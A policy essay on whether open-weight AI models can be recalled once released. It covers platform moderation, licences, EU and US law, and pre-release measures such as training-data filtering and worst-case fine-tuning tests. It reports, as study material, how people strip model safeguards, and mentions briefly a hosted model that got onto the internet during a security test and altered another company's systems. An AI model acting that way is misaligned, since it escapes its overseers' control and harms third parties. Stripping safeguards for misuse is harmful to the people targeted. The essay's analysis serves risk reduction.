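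The rules were not entirely clear. As 404 Media pointed out, the content policy did not specifically prohibit models of real people, and a few of the transferred models were of Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock. But the policy did prohibit sexual content "created without explicit consent", and Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* had presented consent as a central idea behind the company's rules. Many of the models that Transformer found had explicit file names, which made their purpose clear.

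A year later, Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content from the uploaders in the earlier investigation, including the model of the teenage-looking actress, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026). Most of those users still appeared to have accounts, and many similar tools were still available. One user was offering more than a dozen for making fake nude images of people in and around politics.

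Hugging Face appears to remove much of what journalists send it but does not seem to search very hard for the rest. But outsiders cannot see what it removes before anyone writes about it, so the public record may make its efforts look weaker than they are.

### Tools that run in the browser

Many people who want to make a fake nude picture never download a model. They can use a Space, a small web app on Hugging Face that runs a model for them. The technology watchdog AI Forensics set up its own Spaces and recorded what visitors asked for (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). It did not advertise them for sexual use, but 73% of the requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, almost always a woman, and 6.7% involved a minor.

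AI Forensics also tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces, and seven readily undressed a woman in a photograph. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, it found evidence that 3% checked the pictures they produced, but none checked what users typed or uploaded.

Two days after the findings came out, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face to ask what it was doing about them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, and said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what the company had tried and how many Spaces it had removed, and requested a reply by 20 August. Hugging Face does not appear to have published one.

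Hugging Face can switch off a particular Space for every visitor, much as OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, so it is far better placed to deal with harmful Spaces than with downloaded copies. A universal filter may be hard to implement, because outside developers build Spaces in many different ways, but Hugging Face does not need one to switch off a particular Space.

### Models for cyberattacks

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a model that was derived from a capable open-weight model and that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

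Hugging Face removed one model but left similar ones up. The same uploader still offered another derivative of the same base model to anyone who accepted some conditions, and this one's name did not mention hacking. Other uploaders openly presented their models as tools for attacks, and one said that testers had got the uploader's model to write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

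In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, roughly 0.2% of the three million models on the site. The tags make these models easy to find, but it is less clear that Hugging Face should remove them all. A model without safeguards answers requests that the original would refuse, and a security researcher or a novelist may have a good reason to make such requests. A developer of software for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply a model that answers questions.

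The danger is still real. In September, Anthropic tested the base model from which the derivative that Hugging Face removed was made. The base model wrote working exploits for known web browser weaknesses in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

One possible rule is to remove a model if its uploader says it is for attacks. The October removal would fit that rule, but the models that stayed up would not. The rule would also be easy to evade, because an uploader could rename the model and leave the weights unchanged, much as the Civitai archivists did.

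GitHub's policy on synthetic media and AI tools is broader. GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to, and what kind of help its maintainers give users. This would make renaming a project less useful, but staff would have to spend longer on each case.

### Does extra effort reduce use?

The main argument for these measures is friction, the idea that people will give up if something takes more effort. This is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody seems to have measured how many people used a model before and after a platform restricted it, including those who switched to copies elsewhere.

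Civitai's ban could help researchers measure how far a hosting platform can limit access. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues counted downloads of models for imitating real people, and most of those models were on Civitai. If somebody repeated the count and included the copies on Hugging Face, the difference would give a rough idea of the ban's effect. The result would need careful interpretation, because a person who downloads a model once may use it for years.

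The indirect evidence is more encouraging for the platforms. The archivists built a website and a program for moving files in batches, which suggests that scattered, unlabelled files were an obstacle. They also chose another large, free platform, so convenience evidently mattered to them. But their work made access easier for everyone who came after them, and such obstacles limit access much less when a few enthusiasts can remove them for a whole community.

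The requests to AI Forensics' Spaces show that many people will use an easy tool when they come across one, but not what they would do if it closed. Some would try another website. Others would have to learn to run a model at home and perhaps buy a better graphics card, which many probably would not do.

Friction probably prevents some harms better than others. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the first few websites don't work, which spares the classmate real distress. A criminal who expects to make money from an attack has much more reason to keep looking. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he still saw a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Taking those models down would mainly hinder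 people who could not make their own. These people become more dangerous as models do more of the skilled work in an attack.

### The advantages and costs of one dominant platform

Removing a model from a platform has more effect when most people use that platform. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). If users were spread evenly over twenty smaller sites, each removal would affect far fewer of them, and complainants would have to persuade twenty companies to take the model down.

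Strict rules on one site can push a model to another, as Civitai's ban did. If Hugging Face had also blocked the copies, the archivists might have moved to smaller sites or to peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, where no company would respond to complaints and researchers would find it harder to count the copies. Some people conclude that platforms should leave such models where everyone can see them.

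The objection has some force for a popular model like LLaMA, which did spread by torrent, but it is weaker for thousands of obscure add-ons, which few people would keep sharing. It is also unclear how many users would move. Even the Civitai archivists, who were unusually committed, went to another company's website. Leakage seems a better reason for platforms to share lists of hashes and adopt similar rules than for any of them to give up on removal.

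The greater drawback of concentration is that one company's judgement has so much influence. In late 2023, Hugging Face removed several models that could produce recordings of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing, but kept similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that the underlying software's licence ruled out political uses and that Hugging Face did not allow impersonation without consent, although both reasons would seem to apply to the Biden models too.

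There is no direct evidence that Hugging Face treated the Xi and Biden models differently to please the Chinese government, though the suspicion is natural because China had blocked the site shortly before. The platform relies on reports, so the same difference could have arisen if somebody reported only the Xi models. Either way, a user in 2023 could not have predicted from the written rules which president's voice was allowed.

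Who makes these decisions became a more pressing question on 3 September 2026, when the chip company Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole AI industry, that it would support open-weight models "from every model builder", and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips. Clément Delangue, who is staying on, said that the aim was to keep running an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

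Nvidia has also pledged that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks the company's promises. Nvidia presumably means to keep a content policy, although the pledge, taken literally, would rule out removing anything. Its promises are mostly about competition, and Huang mentioned safety only in a list of things that Nvidia's resources could help improve.

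More money could pay for better moderation, but Nvidia's commercial interests may work against it, because people need chips to run open-weight models. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimated that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies and argued that cheaper models would widen its customer base. An owner with that interest has a reason to want a large, active catalogue, but not necessarily to keep a few thousand models for abuse or hacking, which can bring in little revenue and a lot of bad publicity.

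The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). A company that can make a dangerous model much harder to find by removing it from its platform could do the same to a competitor's model.

Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face has not closed. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved. Delangue said the upheaval at Nvidia in November, when Huang left his post and the board reinstated him 11 days later, had not stopped the plan.

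## Can licences or law bring released weights back?

The legal instruments for controlling released weights differ mainly in whom they act on. Hugging Face cannot control a copy of a model on somebody's laptop, but a licence or a criminal law can bind the laptop's owner, if that person can be found.

| Instrument | Who it acts on | Effect on copies people already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Use restrictions in a licence | The holder | The copy stays, though a court might stop a particular use |
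| Copyright takedown notice | The hosting platform | None |
| EU request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The developer | Whatever the developer can persuade holders to do |
| US export-control order | The developer or another exporter | None on copies already abroad |
| Proposed US ban on hosting or serving a model | The platform and the computing provider | Holders lose rented hardware but can use their own |
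| US rule on remote computing | The computing provider | Some Chinese companies lose rented hardware |
| Ban on possessing a harmful tool | The holder | The holder must delete the copy or risk prosecution |
| Ban on a harmful use | The user | The copy stays legal |

### A licence with an update clause

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022). RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence", which lets people copy and change a model but forbids certain uses.

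Clause 7 looks like a recall power because it lets the licensor block uses that break the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and update the model electronically. Users must also make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

None of this could be enforced technically. To restrict a model remotely, the licensor needs a program on the user's computer that checks for permission and won't run without it. Google has something like this in Chrome, because Chrome loads the weights. But people load Stable Diffusion's weights with whatever software they choose. If the developers had put a check in their own software, users could have removed it as easily as they removed the safety checker.

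The duty to update was also legally weak. The licence does not define "latest version", and a user could argue that version 2, with its different text encoder, was a different model. A user with fifty add-ons that work only with version 1.5 could argue that replacing them all went beyond reasonable efforts. Clause 2 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, and nothing in the document ends that permission when a new version comes out.

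Version 2 came with a revised licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022). It still lets the licensor restrict misuse remotely, but it no longer reserves the right to update the model or requires users to keep it up to date.

Meta's Llama 3 licence lets Meta end its agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. This is about as close as a licence gets to a recall, but Meta must first discover the breach and identify the user. Meta also can't use this clause to recall a faulty model from users who have followed the terms.

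### Who enforces a use restriction?

The Stable Diffusion licence forbids uses such as exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include these restrictions in their own terms as an "enforceable provision".

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Kyle Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who writes about software licences, asked who is supposed to enforce the licence. He imagined one organisation releasing a model, a second improving it, and somebody using the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell from the licence whether he could sue the harasser, whether the first organisation could, or whether the second had to. Even a successful lawsuit might produce little more than a promise to stop, because many abusers cannot afford to pay damages.

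Mitchell thought a better licence could do more. It could require each developer to act against violations and report them to the previous developer in the chain, and it could let victims sue. He pointed out that a credible legal threat deters some people, at least those who read the terms and have something to lose. But he wrote that no licence could return all the control that developers give up by releasing their work.

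The organisation behind the parent licence takes a similar view. In its notes on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, it calls the restrictions a deterrent even when nobody is actively enforcing them, but warns that their mere presence "might not be enough".

Enforcement has been rare. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a legal study, describes many repeated violations of AI companies' terms and few responses beyond account suspensions. Suspending an account doesn't stop someone from running weights they have already downloaded.

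A licence can be more effective when a platform acts on it. Gorwa and Veale point to the singing Xi Jinping model, which Hugging Face staff removed based on a licence condition. Hugging Face could remove only its own copy, though.

Many popular models have no use restrictions to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading open-weight models and found that 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use, and another 3.4% were versions of Google's Gemma with a separate use policy. The paper also argues that developers cannot simply add such a policy to a model under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, because the licence already grants broad rights without conditions on use.

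### Restrictions disappear as people modify models

A use restriction is supposed to apply to a model's derivatives as well as the model itself. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced about a million links between models and their derivatives. A program classified each licence by whether it restricted harmful uses. They checked the program against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model. Of the licences it flagged, 96% contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that contained them.

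The team then started from 1,916 restricted models that were not derived from other models, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of derivation. If someone fine-tunes a model, another person merges the result with a second model, and a third person compresses the merged model, the final version is three steps from the original.

The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps.

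Xu and colleagues also found that, for 38% of models one step from the original, an outsider could work out from public records what rules applied. The share was higher at some of the next few steps, but fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. These figures may be too high, because they include models whose public licence contradicts the one they should have inherited.

Restrictions are lost mainly because they are not part of the weights. Fine-tuning a model carries its abilities into the derivative automatically, but somebody has to copy the licence by hand. For comparison, the team scored licences on PyPI, a library of Python software packages, from 1 for strict terms to 0 for permissive ones. When they started from packages with strict licences, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. Python packages normally name the packages they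 depend on, so the original licence is easier to find than a model's.

Other studies of licences have found similar problems. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports a compliance risk or a conflict in the licence labels for 55.46% of the models it analysed. Most of these problems came from missing or poor records, but some people had relabelled derivatives of Llama 3 as Apache 2.0, so the stated licence no longer included Meta's restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for AI models carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. The other 95.8% are not necessarily violations, because developers may have good reasons to put a different licence on their own code.

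Hugging Face could keep models traceable through more steps by requiring a licence for every model. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules for models with no clear licence, and measured the depth at which fewer than a fifth of models remained traceable. Under the first rule, these models inherited their parents' terms. The depth stayed at seven steps until the rule covered at least half of them, because many had no ancestor with a usable licence. The second rule required every model to have a definite licence, with a restrictive one as the default. When it covered three-quarters of the unclear cases, the average depth rose to 19.8 steps.

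The study measures what people can see, which may differ from what the law requires. A duty can still apply even if nobody restates it, but a developer who finds a merged model with no licence may never learn of it. Better labels would help honest users follow the rules but would not make anyone delete a model.

### What a takedown notice can reach

A copyright takedown notice goes to the platform hosting the material. US law protects a site from paying damages for what its users posted if it promptly removes infringing material after receiving a proper notice. This makes removal quick, which is why Meta could get GitHub to disable 403 repositories connected with the LLaMA leak through one notice. The user who posted the material can object, and the site then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

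But the sender has to claim that somebody infringed a copyright. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers and had not allowed them to pass it on, so it had a plausible complaint. Even then, it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, because US law protects works by human authors and an automated calculation produces the weights.

A developer who has allowed everyone to share a model is in a much worse legal position. The Stable Diffusion licence lets anyone distribute copies if they include the licence and its restrictions, so the people who restored version 1.5 after Runway deleted it were probably within their rights. Microsoft had released the largest WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0 and VibeVoice under the similarly permissive MIT licence, so it had little basis to complain about re-uploads of either.

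A notice is also of little use against a torrent or a private copy.

### Europe's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026.

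This is a request under Article 93, but a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article has no exception for open-weight models. The Act exempts some of them from paperwork, but not those classed as posing a systemic risk (roughly, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU).

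A developer can easily comply for a hosted model by switching it off. Restricting or withdrawing an open-weight model would mean deleting the official page and ending any hosted service. A recall is harder to interpret because the Act defines the term only for an AI *system*, a finished product such as a chatbot, and not for a model. Recalling a system means any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider or the disabling of its use.

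If the Commission applied the same idea to models, the word "aiming" would matter a lot. A developer could ask hosting platforms to remove re-uploads and give them hashes of the files. It could also tell cloud companies to stop serving the model, and email everyone who had given an address to download it. It could not delete the remaining copies, but it could argue that this was not negligent because deleting them was impossible. The Act does not specify how much effort would be enough, and the power is too new for much practice to have developed.

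Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the change is large. As a rule of thumb, that means the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Most fine-tuned versions use far less. It is unclear whether recalling the original would oblige its developer to pursue thousands of versions that other people made.

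National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, which lets them order a business to stop using or selling a product built on a faulty model, even if the model's developer is on another continent. Such orders could reach many companies that already hold the weights. But the Act's duties for people who use AI systems do not cover personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist with a copy at home would not have to comply.

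In 2025, Özcan and colleagues at a Brussels think tank concluded that current governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of open-weight models, partly because nobody can recall the models after release. The Commission's new powers give it more control over what a developer does next, but they do not make it possible to recall released models.

### The US order that shut down two hosted models

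In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers.

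The models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable abilities. One alternative was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, it was released under an MIT licence the day after the order.

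The order applied to a developer that controlled every copy its customers used. A similar order against the developer of GLM-5.2 would not have affected copies people had already downloaded, even if the developer had been American.

US export law has also tended not to restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework introduced export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the controls covered only closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for published weights because it left most open AI development outside the controls. The exemption has some logic, since controlling the export of a file makes little sense when anyone abroad can download it. The Trump administration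 abandoned the whole framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The newer, officially voluntary US review of advanced models reportedly has a similar gap. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that open-weight models made by US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the rules. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote that the exemption also seemed to cover Chinese models, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the rules.

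MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objected that publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. His example was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason to test 1.2 less thoroughly just because people could download it. His case is stronger because released weights are hard to recall, which makes a review before release the last one that can stop every copy.

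### Which chokepoints can export controls still reach?

Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many users depend on and only a few companies control. Once a model's weights are public, the obvious candidates are the platforms that distribute it and the companies that rent out computers to run it.

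MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety review. He argues that people would have to get these models from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

This overstates how much people depend on these companies, since LLaMA spread by torrent and a small model runs on a laptop. But most businesses would not risk using a banned model, and most casual users would not go looking for one. MacCarthy admits that US law cannot easily reach companies and users abroad, and suggests cooperating with China on a few shared dangers.

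Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that export controls fail to achieve their aims and have serious unintended consequences, but that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Its disagreement with supporters of export controls is mostly about whether the government should force those firms to act.

By September 2026, some people in Washington wanted to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to another Lawfare commentary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

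The government has since restricted access to computing, though for a different purpose. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Using advanced chips in such data centres now requires a licence (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The Commerce Department's export office said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

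The new rule depends on who the customer is, whichever model they run. A government could write a similar rule for particular models, but it would be harder to enforce. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine may not know which weights its customer has loaded. It could check files against a list of hashes, but a customer could defeat that by changing a single weight. Identifying the model would be easier for a company such as OpenRouter, which advertises each model by name.

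Control over computing also does little about models as small as Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose users have no need to rent anything.

### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought such a challenge against the government's licensing rules for exporting encryption software. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

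Rozenshtein (2024) distinguishes weights from source code in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

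The opposing argument is that language models are made from human expression and produce more of it. A Lawfare article calls them models of "pure speech" and argues that they deserve the strongest protection. The government would then have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and was narrowly designed to achieve it. Preventing a pandemic would surely qualify, but requiring a licence for every large model might still fail because it would cover so many harmless ones.

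Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for the weights themselves, but a government could still use a licensing system to block a model because it disliked the model's political answers, whether or not a court considered the file speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building free-speech protections into any licensing system because courts have not settled whether weights are speech. That could mean narrow criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge.

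### Laws against possessing a tool or misusing it

Criminal law can still apply to a person who holds a copy of a model that no one else controls. In February 2025 the British government announced a new offence of making, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence is in the Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Commons passed that June and sent to the House of Lords. British offences often take effect some time after Parliament approves them, so this one may not be in force even if the bill has become law.

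The offence applies to anyone who holds the model, regardless of who released it or whether the original page still exists. Police who find the file on a suspect's computer do not have to prove that the suspect made an image with it. The offence also gives uploaders a strong reason not to share such a tool, and gives platforms a clear reason to remove it when they receive a report.

The bill's reach depends on the word "designed", which covers things made or adapted for producing abuse images. A LoRA trained on pictures of victims would clearly qualify. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably would not, because its developers made it for general use. This protects millions of innocent users, but it also lets offenders keep the base model, which they can misuse by writing prompts for it.

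Laws against harmful uses cover that gap. Britain already prohibits making or possessing realistic abuse images of children, including computer-generated ones, whichever model produced them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because these laws regulate users and, in the American case, platforms, they still apply when an offender moves from a deleted model to a newer one.

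Such laws work best when a harmful act leaves evidence and the threat of prison deters people. They are less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because prosecution would come too late.

A government could respond to that danger by banning possession of the model, including copies that people had downloaded legally. It would have to define which derivatives were covered and give people time to delete their files, as some countries have done with amnesties before a gun ban. It would also have to reach people who had the model without knowing it because a program had downloaded it and left it in a cache.

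## What can developers do before release instead, and do they do it?

A ban on possession would have to reach every copy of a model. Before release, the developer has all the copies, so it can still change the model, test it, delay it or decide not to publish it. Any changes it makes at that stage will be in every copy that people later download.

Some precautions are optional for anyone who downloads the model, though. Several companies publish a companion program that screens questions and answers. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable, and the filters can prevent accidents, but anyone can run the model without them. To hinder somebody who wants harmful answers, the developer has to build the precaution into the weights or act before the weights are public.

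### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous. Stability AI did this when it removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. Researchers have since tested whether the same approach can keep language models from learning dangerous biology.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, all with the same design, 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

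The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to be flagged, and the team kept them without further checks. A small language model then judged whether each flagged document was about dangerous biology. The two stages together took less than 1% of the computing used for training. For the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total.

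The team then gave the models a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to know to make biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly, and the team saw no decline in their other abilities.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjusting the weights, using 300 million tokens. The models still resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the team had added after their initial training. This is probably because a safeguard added afterwards only hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little more training can bring it back, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

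O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when given it along with a question. People often connect language models to a search tool, which can supply such information automatically. A safeguard added after training helped against supplied information, but none of the defences the team tested held when it combined supplied information with further training.

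It is unclear how much giving a model information it lacks would help it with a long, difficult task. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than beginners at finding answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The experiment is encouraging, but the models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a test where guessing gets a quarter. The 300 million tokens of further training were about one two-thousandth of the original amount, and an attacker with more money could train for much longer. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of training steps may be cheap to run.

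Filtering will probably work better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking is an especially difficult case because people who defend computers need much the same knowledge as those who attack them.

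OpenAI had little success with a milder form of filtering. For its gpt-oss models, it reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related collections. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had included all of that text. The two did about equally well on biology, which may be because half of a large collection is enough to learn from.

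### Weights that need permission to run

Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes, but more training can still undo current safeguards of this kind.

A more ambitious idea is to let people download a model without letting them run it freely. With hardware locking, the developer ties the model to particular secure chips, which run it only after checking that it is authorised. With encrypted weights, the file is useless without a key that the developer controls. Either method could restore some of the developer's power to withdraw a model, because the developer could stop authorising its use. The Stable Diffusion licence claimed a right to restrict use remotely, and these methods could give developers a technical way to enforce such a right.

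The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this approach conceptually promising but says nobody has demonstrated it with a model anywhere near the frontier. One kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Casper and colleagues report that it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many. Hardware locking needs specialised chips that many smaller developers could not afford.

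A developer could instead publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server. The user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every word the model produced, which would slow the model down. Attackers might also reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how hard that would be for a large model.

All these methods would make users depend on the developer again, which takes away some of the control that people want from open weights. Casper and colleagues therefore don't count such models as open-weight in the usual sense, and discuss them as a possible step toward full release. A lock would also have to hold on every copy, since one unlocked copy could spread like any other file.

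### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. These tests are not enough for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals. Toh and Jain illustrate the problem with a model, A, that passes its tests but has derivatives that would fail them. Nobody has to test the derivatives before people use them.

A developer can try to anticipate those derivatives through worst-case testing. Before release, it makes the most dangerous version of the model it can, keeps that version private, and measures its capabilities. If the results are alarming, the developer can still withhold the original.

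OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how capable a determined attacker could make the model in biology and hacking, and whether it would then exceed what people could already get elsewhere. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to estimate what this attacker might achieve.

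They compared the altered model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues got the model to comply with almost every unsafe request without reducing its general ability. Refusal training would therefore have given very little protection against this attacker.

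The altered model improved substantially in biology. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability, which remained below o3's. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless testers gave it hints.

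OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not substantially advance it. The company says this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the models.

The study is useful because it could have produced a result OpenAI didn't want. Its comparison with other open-weight models was also a strict test of gpt-oss, since the team had not altered the other models in the same way. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback.

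A harder problem is that the tests measured only what OpenAI could do with the model in 2025. The weights will stay the same, but methods of adapting them and the tools people connect to them will improve. An attacker can try again with the same file years later. OpenAI can also repeat its tests, but a worrying result would come too late to stop the release.

The answer also depends on which attacker the testers imagine. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave this vague and argues that they should specify the attacker before testing, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues specified several of these, which makes it easier to see that their reassurance covers a well-funded group in 2025 but not a government able to train its own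 models.

### Finding faults while the model is still hosted

Staged release means giving small or vetted groups access to a model before publishing its weights. This lets testers find some of the faults while the developer can still withdraw the model. Withdrawal remains possible only if testers use the model on the developer's servers. If they receive the files, somebody may leak them, as happened with LLaMA.

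The Chinese company Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3, announcing the model on 14 August 2026 but holding back the weights. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, Z.AI explained that the model had become better than planned at finding security weaknesses and that the company wanted to strengthen its protections first. According to the model's documentation, its hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests Z.AI used, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

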